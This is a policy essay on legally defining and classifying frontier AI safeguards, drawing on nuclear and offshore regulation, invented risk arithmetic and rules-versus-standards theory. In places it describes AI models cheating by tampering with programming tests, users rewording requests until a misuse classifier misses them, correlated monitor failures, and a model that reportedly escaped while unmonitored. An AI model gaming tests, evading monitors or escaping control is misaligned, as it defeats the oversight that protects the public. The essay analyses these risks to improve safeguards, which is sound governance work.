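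Relying on a list of events may be a bigger weakness for AI than for reactors. Bloomfield and Rushby, who research the safety of critical systems, warn in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) that listing enough events to cover an AI application adequately may be difficult.

**Access control on weights.** Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifier or the monitor, so three of the tests include the access control. The EU result is doubtful because the control protects the company's servers and is arguably not a component of the service that customers use, although the European Commission's draft guidelines could include cybersecurity systems.

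**Capability evaluation suite.** Company frameworks commonly require such tests before the developer applies safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a wrong result could leave the classifier switched off. The British test covers the suite because preventing such mistakes is one of its purposes. The US criteria cover equipment that has to work during and after an accident, and the suite finished its work months earlier. (The separate US term "basic component", which extends to testing services, might still cover it.)

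**Training grader.** If the grader gives full marks when a model passes a programming test by tampering with the test, the company is training the model to cheat, and the model may do so again in a customer's network. Whether the grader's failure "could cause or contribute substantially" to a major accident depends on how indirect an effect the company counts. A grader that scores refusals of weapons requests almost certainly qualifies, while one that scores French translations probably doesn't.

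*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of recent work on safety cases for frontier AI, gives a good reason to include the suite and the grader. It objects that this work concentrates on the decision to release a model, although a safety case should follow a system from early development until its retirement. It points out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that the final tests are only one part of the argument. A definition that covers only equipment working during an accident similarly leaves out the development work that safety depends on.

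**Staff who can halt a deployment.** All four tests classify things, so they could cover the software switch these staff use but not the staff themselves. Other definitions would cover the job. In France it could be an "activity important for protection", and the IAEA has the term "important human task". Feakins and colleagues criticise a suggestion in the safety case literature that arguments about a developer's organisation matter only for less capable systems. They think a sound organisation matters more as systems become more capable, which seems right if the last safeguard is a person.

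### The monitor's importance in invented numbers

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses invented numbers that are far too high for a real catastrophe. Users send the company 100 harmful requests a year that the model would answer if nothing stopped it. The classifier misses 5% of them, so 5 get through. The monitor misses 20% of those 5, so one harmful answer reaches a user. Stolen weights, a separate path to the same harm, add 0.1 events a year, for a total of 1.1 events a year.

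Engineers can now calculate the two importance measures from § 50.69 for the monitor. If the monitor always failed, there would be 5.1 events a year instead of 1.1, so its risk achievement worth is 5.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 4.6. If it never failed, only the 0.1 from stolen weights would remain, so its Fussell-Vesely value is 1 − (0.1 ÷ 1.1), or about 0.91. Both are well above the thresholds of 2 and 0.005 in the nuclear industry's guideline.

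Now suppose that the requests that fool the classifier also tend to fool the monitor, which misses 80% of them.

| | Monitor misses 20% of what the classifier misses | Monitor misses 80% of what the classifier misses |
|---|---|---|
| Events a year | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Events if the monitor never failed | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Events if the monitor always failed | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Fussell-Vesely | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Risk achievement worth | 4.6 | 1.2 |

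The risk achievement worth falls below 2 because the monitor now stops so little that losing it would add little risk. The Fussell-Vesely value stays near 1 because a perfect monitor would still remove almost all the risk. Exceeding one threshold is enough, so the monitor remains a candidate for the high class. An engineer who looked only at risk achievement worth would apply less care to a safeguard that badly needs improving.

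The company might not notice the difference in its own tests. Suppose it tests the monitor separately on all 100 requests and the monitor misses 20. Those 20 might include one of the 5 requests that get past the classifier, or four of them. The monitor's miss rate is 20% either way, but the second case produces almost four times as many events. To tell the cases apart, the company has to test the monitor on requests that got past the classifier, and it may not have many of those.

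The nuclear thresholds also work poorly for this company. A safeguard that misses more than half of what reaches it can never have a risk achievement worth above 2, because removing it would less than double the number of events. The threshold of 0.005 is too low, because an item would fall below it here only if its failures added less than one event in about 180 years. Nearly every safeguard would rank as significant, including the access control on weights (0.09), so the classification wouldn't help the company decide where to spend its time.

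The calculation is more useful for finding single mistakes that disable several safeguards. If one bad software update switches off both the classifier and the monitor, the total rises to 100.1 events, 91 times the original figure. The total rises to the same level if the evaluation suite wrongly indicates that the model is harmless and the company launches it with neither safeguard. The suite therefore ranks as significant, but only if the analysts included it in the risk model.

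### Drawing the boundary of the system

Bloomfield and Rushby first ask "What is the system?" They warn that engineers cause failures when they define the system as only the equipment or the algorithm and leave out the people and organisations that use it. Safety depends on the surroundings as well as the equipment or algorithm. For example, the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but approves software only as part of a particular function on a particular aircraft.

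Developers of general-purpose models can't draw the boundary as neatly, because they don't know every use in advance. Suppose the company tested its classifier on a chatbot, and a customer then gives the same model a web browser and permission to run programs. The monitor checks the model's answers, but the harm may now come from the model's actions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly says that the boundary of the term "frontier AI" moves with a model's tools, permissions and operating environment as well as with technical progress. A classification would therefore have to record the configuration it applies to.

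Even within a fixed boundary, the trained model's safe behaviour is not a separate part. The company can't remove the model's tendency to refuse, test it separately and replace it, as a plant operator can with a valve, because the same weights that produce refusals also produce computer code and poetry. Training the model further to improve its chemistry may also change its refusals.

This matters even if the company tells the inspector that it relies only on the classifier and the monitor. The figure of 100 requests already excludes requests the model refuses. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses 900 of them. Without the refusals, the total would be 10.1 events a year instead of 1.1, so the company relies on them heavily. It could estimate the effect of refusals by testing a version of the model that it hadn't trained to refuse, but would have to repeat the comparison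 after each round of training.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that when engineers cannot fully assure a component, they add a "guard", a separate and simpler check that they can assure strongly. A reactor's protection system works this way, using a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow without modelling every detail of the core. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of such designs in the company and national AI frameworks they examined, which relied on adjusting the model itself, an approach they compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

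A guard is most useful when checking something is much easier than producing it. Software can check whether a test computer is connected to the internet. But no simple rule can determine whether an answer about viruses would help someone make a weapon, so the company's monitor has to be another AI model, which is also hard to assure. Simple guards therefore work better for the isolation and the access control than for the model's answers. They can still fail, as OpenAI's network isolation did in July 2026.

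Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", covering the first and largest stage of training, because the stages of development affect each other. The same objection applies to a list of eight items if the company studies each one alone. Nuclear engineers reduce this problem by starting with a function of the whole plant and tracing what it depends on. The company could start, for example, with "keep weapons advice from users" and trace that function through the monitor and the classifier to the examples used to train them. Feakins and colleagues accept analysis of components in a safety case if it is part of an argument about the whole system.

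### Safeguards that share causes of failure

Multiplying failure rates can make layers of AI safeguards look very strong. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a single technique fails one time in 100, while several techniques that fail independently all fail together only once in 10 billion. Independence, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also stresses, matters as much for AI safeguards as it does for backup pumps.

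A 1961 accident shows how far the result can be from the calculation. A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes how one bomb began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, leaving only one switch to prevent an explosion.

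AI safeguards may share causes of failure that are harder to see. If the company builds its classifier and monitor from the same base model and trains them on the same examples, a request in a rare dialect could fool both. Buying the monitor from another company might not solve the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than if their failures had been independent. Combining five of them by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

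Those models were writing programs, not looking for weapons requests, so the company can't use the result to put a number on its own monitor. The result still suggests that the company should measure shared failures rather than assume that a second model is independent. Bloomfield and Rushby think that diverse components almost certainly improve reliability, but that it is very difficult to show by how much in a particular case.

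### Adversaries and frequent updates

The classifier's failure rate, unlike a pump's, can rise because someone wants it to fail. A user whose request is blocked can reword it and try again. If each new wording has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 wordings has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If a user then publishes the successful wording, the classifier might start missing 50% of requests instead of 5%. In this invented example, the total would rise from 1.1 to 10.1 events a year without any change to the company's software.

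Security engineers deal with this by designing for a specified attacker, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a "design basis threat". The company could require its classifier to withstand an expert with 10,000 attempts and a month to make them (these figures are invented too). A tester can check that standard, while a yearly failure rate depends on who attacks. The company would still have to revise the standard when attackers got better tools, including better AI models.

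Frequent changes to the model make past evidence less useful. A nuclear operator may keep the same valve for decades and collect years of test results, but if the company releases a new model every three months, it never gets a long record of how one model and one monitor work together. A new model might phrase dangerous answers in ways the monitor misses, so the failure rate can change even if nobody modifies the monitor. Boeing similarly relied on an outdated safety assessment after it extended MCAS to low speeds.

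### How nuclear regulators treat AI inside a plant

Nuclear operators face the reverse problem when they want to put AI into systems that regulators already classify. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK ONR and the US NRC published joint principles for this in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). According to its disclaimer, the document is neither a set of requirements nor guidance.

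The regulators sort AI systems by how much a failure would matter and how independently the AI acts. The most demanding group is AI that rates high on both, such as AI that optimises a reactor's control and protection. People may not have time to check its output, so either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must deal with its failure. A failure would matter just as much in AI that helps engineers design a safety system, but the engineers can check its output before they use it.

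Under this scheme, the invented company's monitor would be in the most demanding group because it acts before anyone can check its decision. The evaluation suite would be in the group whose output people can check, since staff can examine its results before a launch. The scheme therefore treats both as significant, while the US safety-related test excludes the suite.

Existing classification schemes still apply to AI inside a plant. Its class depends partly on whether it could introduce or miss a fault, and on whether people can verify its output another way. The regulators warn that the result may not be obvious. In their example, using AI to find unnecessary turbine maintenance could affect reactor safety, although the two seem to have little to do with each other. If the operator cuts too much maintenance, the turbine may shut down more often, forcing the reactor to shut down as well and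 putting extra demands on its safety systems.

The regulators also say that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. A § 50.69 analysis needs such probabilities, so an analyst could not estimate the 5% and 20% in the invented example with much confidence. Much like Bloomfield and Rushby, the regulators answer that an operator can use conventional equipment to restrict the AI's outputs to a safe range, and then rely on that equipment instead of the AI.

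The regulators also treat changes to a model as a safety issue. Retraining can introduce new biases, and earlier evidence of good performance can quickly become obsolete. Test results may also not apply when the same software is used in a new location. The regulators give the example of an operator that trained a vision system to spot fires in an ordinary auxiliary building and wants to reuse it in a room with safety-related equipment.

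None of this has led the NRC to write a special class for AI. In a 2024 assessment of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, the NRC found its framework "generally sufficient", though some areas could need clarification. A year later, NRC data scientist Matt Dennis reported in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (2025) that the assessment had identified possible gaps in 71 guides, including those on software for critical applications and on initial test programmes that might omit AI. His working group considered nine options and preferred various kinds of guidance. It ranked a new regulation among the less desirable options, given the known uses of AI in the industry and the maturity of the technology.

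Britain is also using guidance and trials. In March, ONR (2026) published a route map that relates the risk of deploying AI to its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. In an international exercise on AI for real-time plant monitoring, participants wrote a mock safety case to see what regulators would need, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

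The three nuclear regulators advise using the simplest suitable technology, and they say that AI may be very hard to justify where its failure would be severe enough. A nuclear operator can then leave the AI out and fit an ordinary controller. The invented company can follow that advice for its network isolation and access control, but it cannot leave out the AI model, which is its product.

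## Binding definition, guidance or both: the arguments for frontier AI

The four tests produced different lists of safeguards for the invented developer. A legislature that wants comparable lists from every developer has to choose a test, decide how precisely to word it, and decide whether the definition should be binding. Lawyers and economists were studying the precision of legal rules decades before large language models existed.

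### What makes a definition precise

In the early 1980s the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) generally favoured precise agency rules. It had told the securities regulator, for example, to state its standards as rules "to the maximum feasible extent". The law professor Colin Diver, who wrote a report for ACUS and developed part of it into an article, thought agencies could make rules too rigid as well as too vague.

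Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) divides precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have a settled meaning among the people who use it, accessible if they can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the rule-maker wanted. Diver illustrates these with rules for when airline pilots must retire. A ban on flying after the sixtieth birthday is transparent and easy to apply, but it grounds many fit pilots and may let some unfit ones keep flying. A ban on pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk" fits the purpose better, but people will disagree about what it means. Tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight might be objective and accurate, but they take a lot of work to apply.

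An AI law could take any of these forms. It could name "software that screens users' requests", which an engineer can easily identify, but that definition would leave out the isolation of the test environment. It could cover any measure whose failure could contribute substantially to severe harm, which would include the isolation but leave developers arguing about whether the training grader is covered. Or it could contain tables that combine a model's capabilities, its number of users and the measured miss rate of each safeguard. The tables might classify safeguards well until companies replaced the models the drafters had in mind.

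According to Diver, adding a list of factors to a vague test doesn't help much if nobody specifies what the factors mean or how much weight each one gets. An AI law that required developers to consider "autonomy, scale and reversibility" would have this problem. A list of examples is more useful, because an engineer who finds an item on the list doesn't have to weigh any factors.

A rule's transparency also depends on whether its readers share an understanding of its words. If everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the two pilot rules would be equally clear. The NRC made a similar argument in 2022, when it said that people already understood "important to safety". Frontier AI developers have had only about three years of published frameworks to settle on shared meanings, and OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what "in conjunction with" meant.

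Diver suggested measuring all three qualities by experiment. Researchers would give hypothetical cases to a sample of the people who must use a rule, then record how often the participants agreed with each other, how often they reached the answer the rule-maker wanted, and how long they took. He thought this would be expensive and the measures approximate. But an AI definition might apply to only ten companies, so testing it this way before making it binding seems inexpensive and worthwhile. A regulator could give safety engineers at each company the draft wording and the eight items from the worked example.

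### When a precise definition pays for itself

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to use, because everyone who applies a standard has to work out what it requires.

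The number of applications therefore matters. If mistakes cost the same under both wordings, the precise one is cheaper overall once:

number of applications > extra drafting cost ÷ saving per application

In an invented example, a precise definition of a safeguard costs 20 million to draft, including research and consultation, and a vague one costs 2 million. Each round, in which one developer classifies all its safeguards and the regulator checks the result, costs 0.4 million with the precise definition and 1 million with the vague one. The precise definition breaks even after (20 − 2) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 30 rounds, which ten developers would complete in three years if each classified its safeguards once a year.

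If the regulator has to rewrite the precise definition every two years at full cost, the definition never breaks even. Developers make only 20 classifications between rewrites, which saves 12 million, less than the extra 18 million spent on drafting. Two years is a realistic interval, since EU legislators adopted the AI Act's definition of "safety component" in 2024 and amended it in July 2026.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

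| Assumption | Applications to break even | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Ten developers classify once a year | 30 | 3 years |
| Five developers classify once a year | 30 | 6 years |
| Ten developers classify every quarter | 30 | 9 months |
| Ten developers classify once a year, and mistakes cost 0.5 million more per application under the precise wording | 180 | 18 years |
| Ten developers classify once a year, and mistakes cost 0.5 million more per application under the vague wording | 17 | About 20 months |

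Rapid progress in AI favours a precise definition, because developers that release models more often have to classify their safeguards more often. But rapid progress also makes the definition outdated sooner.

The cost of mistakes could easily outweigh everything else. A precise list that omits test-environment isolation might save every developer a little staff time and then contribute to a very expensive accident, but a vague test might also let a developer leave the isolation out. Nobody has good figures for either cost, so the formula is more useful for identifying what a regulator needs to find out than for choosing between the wordings.

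Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what a law requires if they can easily find out in advance what that is. American utilities similarly complained that they might learn what "important to safety" meant only from an inspector. Flexible standards also let companies take advantage of what they know and the regulator doesn't. A developer knows better than the regulator what a safeguard costs, so it can exaggerate the cost when the two argue about whether the safeguard is necessary.

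A definition's precision and its legal force are separate choices. In nuclear regulation, General Design Criterion 1 is binding but vague, and the industry's precise importance thresholds appear in guidance. A legislature could likewise make an AI definition binding without making it detailed.

### The case for binding terms

Under the American state laws, two developers could both report that all their critical safeguards had worked but mean different things by "critical safeguards". If both had to apply the same legal test, a regulator could compare their lists and ask why one had included its training graders and the other had not.

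Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make a related argument in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* for setting limits on acceptable risk in advance. They think such limits would help companies allocate safety resources consistently, make them act on their risk estimates, and discourage them from rationalizing whatever level of risk suits them. They also think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to set these limits. The argument about legitimacy applies to safeguards too, since a company that decides which safeguards count also decides how much risk the public bears. But Koessler and colleagues would let risk limits inform decisions about AI models without determining them, because risk estimates are still too unreliable.

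Other researchers also want terms settled early. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology for AI. Several of the researchers it covers, including Campos, Judge, Manheim and Wasil, want risk categories and acceptable limits set in advance. Ortega suggests that developers decide beforehand which events count as reportable incidents. This would reduce arguments after an accident, but the developer would still choose the definition.

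A binding definition would also let Illinois's auditors report a breach when a developer's framework leaves out a safeguard, and a regulator could then act before the omission led to an accident.

A binding definition would prevent only some of the quiet changes companies make to their commitments. It could stop a developer from dropping access control from its list of safeguards, but it would not have stopped Anthropic from excluding sophisticated insiders from its security standard in 2025. Access control would have stayed on the list but would have had to withstand fewer kinds of attacker. To prevent that, a law would also need minimum performance standards or a rule that the regulator must approve such changes.

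### The case for guidance

The researchers who favour flexibility have a strong argument about how little anyone knows. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, compare specific rules with safety cases, in which the developer chooses its own methods and argues that they are good enough. They think safety cases work better when:

- experts have little confidence about which precise actions will reduce risk
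- rules are slow and difficult to change once they exist
- developers know much more than regulators
- the regulated activity is very risky
- the law covers only a few companies, and they can afford the work

They think most of these conditions are likely to hold for frontier AI, and that high risk is at least possible. Their point about the number of companies fits the break-even formula, because with a handful of developers, a regulator has few applications over which to spread the cost of drafting.

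Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that specific rules have advantages. Rules give companies more legal certainty, and they are usually public and fairly short, so outsiders can check them. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and a regulator that judges it has more room to favour a company unfairly, although lobbyists may find it easier to influence the writing of a rule. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could publish how they review safety cases, explain individual decisions or submit to audits themselves.

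Much of their case is against rules that require specific safety practices, such as a particular test or training technique. A definition that only identifies safeguards prescribes much less. A developer that doesn't know exactly how reliable a classifier is can still say that it relied on the classifier when it released a model. This lack of knowledge is more of a problem for indirect causes, such as a flawed training grader, and making the definition binding wouldn't change that.

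Guidance doesn't prevent box-ticking either, because a developer could meet a flexible definition with an impressive but empty argument. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into "hard standards", which they consider too rigid for documents that engineers should keep revising. But they also warn about "paper safety", in which people produce a safety case as a bureaucratic exercise and someone rubber-stamps it. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly believe they do.

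Opponents of a binding definition can also point to the North Sea, where operators poorly understood how degraded equipment outside the safety-critical class could affect an accident. An AI company might similarly neglect everything outside a legal definition. But companies can also neglect safeguards when there is no legal definition. No statute specified which of OpenAI's model safeguards mattered, and the model that escaped in July 2026 was reportedly running without any monitoring. A general duty to maintain unclassified systems would reduce the problem in both cases.

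In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett and colleagues consider each kind of requirement separately, asking how specific it should be at most and who should specify it. They apply these questions to nine safety practices, including model evaluations, protection of model weights, monitoring of misuse and research on AI risks. Firm wording seems easier for protecting weights, where an engineer can identify the files and the people with access to them, than for setting research priorities.

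They favour general principles at first and more specific rules later. This is sensible if regulators learn quickly enough to write the later rules. Other industries give some reason to doubt that they will, because the NRC abandoned its definition of "important to safety" after six years of work and OSHA has been considering changes to its equipment list since 2013.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

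A legislature might reasonably ask whether nuclear history should influence its decision at all. Hatz reviews works on the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation, whose authors disagree about how well the comparison between nuclear technology and AI works. Common objections are that AI is general-purpose software with no clear physical form, is dominated by private companies, changes very fast and is hard for outsiders to monitor, and that people disagree about its risks.

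Many of these objections are aimed at comparisons with nuclear weapons or international inspectors, and apply less well to those with power plants. Private companies own many reactors, and nuclear regulators already classify software. An inspector with a legal right to enter a developer's offices doesn't have to detect a secret programme in another country. But the objections about speed and disagreement over risk apply in full, because a classification scheme needs some stability and some agreement about what it should prevent.

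Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even if the technologies differ a lot, because it can supply concepts and warnings, and because finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This seems right for the term "important to safety", which is a good warning against attaching a duty to an undefined class, however similar or different reactors and language models are. The evidence is still thin, though, because history is a single case without a control group, as authors in the review point out. Offshore, chemical and aviation rules provide a few more cases, but they don't show how the same industry would have fared under different definitions.

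Three other objections are more specific to classifying safeguards.

**There is no agreed list of hazardous events.** Feakins and colleagues say it is unclear which hazardous events a frontier AI developer should identify, and they ask who would decide. Sources also differ on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. The American state laws set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Feakins and colleagues quote Clymer and colleagues, who refer to thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Buhl and colleagues give tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophic risk, although their sample safety case uses 1,000 deaths. A safeguard that prevents an accident with 200 deaths would matter under the state laws but not necessarily under the other thresholds.

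This problem is more serious for a definition modelled on the American "safety-related" class than for one modelled on the British offshore definition, which needs no list of events. Legislators can choose a number for the size of the harm, as three states have, but they can't decide by vote which chains of events would lead to it.

**Companies have little data on failures.** An AI developer may replace a model within months, before it has built up an operating record as long as a reactor's. Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates highly unreliable and warn that strict limits could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. A binding numerical cut-off for safeguards, like the importance thresholds used in nuclear regulation, would therefore be premature. Classifying by function needs much less data, and nuclear regulators did it before they had much experience with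 operating plants.

Rough risk models could still help. Koessler and colleagues propose that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, map the ways an AI model could contribute to harm, estimate the capability at which the risk would exceed that level, and identify safeguards that would bring it back down. The method is meant to set capability thresholds, but the last step also produces a list of the safeguards the company depends on. That list could be useful even if the numbers behind it were too uncertain to serve as a legal limit.

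A misuse classifier can become less effective as attackers learn to evade it, and they could use a published list of safeguards to decide where to concentrate their efforts. However, the classifier protects the public from both deliberate and accidental harm, so it belongs on the list. Attackers mainly affect how strong the classifier has to be and how often the company should test it.

Drafters who borrow wording from safety law would need to mention deliberate acts. Feakins and colleagues note that safety and security have traditionally been separate fields, and the EU excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from its definition of "safety component" for infrastructure. If an AI law copied that exclusion, access controls on model weights might fall outside the definition.

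### Ways to combine them

A law could set a binding definition of a safeguard by function and leave the list of typical safeguards to a regulator's guidance. For example, the definition could cover any system, software or activity that a developer relies on to show that the risk of severe harm is acceptable, or whose failure could contribute substantially to such harm. The first criterion resembles the French nuclear definition, and the second resembles the British offshore one. The guidance could then list classifiers, output monitors, test-environment isolation, access controls on model weights and capability evaluations. To give the list some force, the law could treat a listed item as a safeguard unless the developer proved otherwise, much as British courts treat Approved Codes of Practice.

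This would also change the result of the invented example. Suppose the binding test stays the same and the regulator spends 3 million every two years updating the examples. If the examples save developers as much work as before, the definition breaks even after about three and a half years. A definition that needs a full rewrite every two years never breaks even.

Developers would have a reason to claim that they don't rely on an inconvenient safeguard. But a company that made this claim about its classifier would have to justify releasing the model without counting the classifier's protection. The test therefore works best if the law also requires a safety case or some other written justification.

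The regulator's guidance could also weaken a good definition. The European Commission's draft guidelines do this for infrastructure by largely replacing the AI Act's failure test with a list of six safety functions. Courts could overrule the guidance, but companies might follow it for years before anyone brought a case.

A legislature that isn't ready to write a definition could start by requiring each developer to submit a list of the safeguards it relies on, with its reasons. Buhl and colleagues suggest a similar first stage for safety cases, in which developers would submit them but the regulator could not block a release. The regulator could compare the lists to see which items developers disagree about, and use what it learns to write rules later.

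Without a legal test, though, a careless developer could comply by submitting a very short list, which was the weakness of OSHA's 2013 idea. A functional definition and an independent verifier, as on British oil platforms, would make this harder. The Illinois auditors could serve as verifiers, but Buhl and colleagues point out that AI expertise is concentrated in the companies and that regulators don't yet have the capacity to review safety cases properly. To avoid helping attackers, developers could publish the kinds of safeguard they use and give the details only to the regulator and the verifier.

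**Industry standards.** In 2026 Feakins and colleagues called for standards on the hazards behind companies' capability and safety levels. They compare these levels to Safety Integrity Levels, which engineers in other industries use to specify how much a safety function must reduce a risk. The car industry has its own version in ISO 26262. A comparable AI standard would define hazards, not safeguards, but would make it easier to tell whether two companies' lists covered the same dangers. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge long-standing reservations about Safety Integrity Levels. Standards can also take longer to write than legislators expect, and delays in writing standards were one reason the EU postponed its high-risk AI rules.

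Legislators can let an agency update part of a law without new legislation. In the EU, the Commission does this through delegated acts, which may change only non-essential parts. A list of examples in an annex would probably count as non-essential, but the central definition might not. California already requires a yearly review of who counts as a frontier developer and could extend that review to cover safeguards, although the legislature would still have to act on the recommendations.

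A sunset clause, which makes a provision expire on a set date, would force legislators to revisit the definition. In the invented example with ten developers, a precise definition costs 6 million more than the vague one if it expires after two years, but 6 million less if it lasts four. Expiry could also leave other parts of the law referring to an undefined term, and opponents could remove the definition by delaying its renewal. A review clause that keeps the old wording in force until it is replaced avoids both problems, but puts less pressure on legislators.
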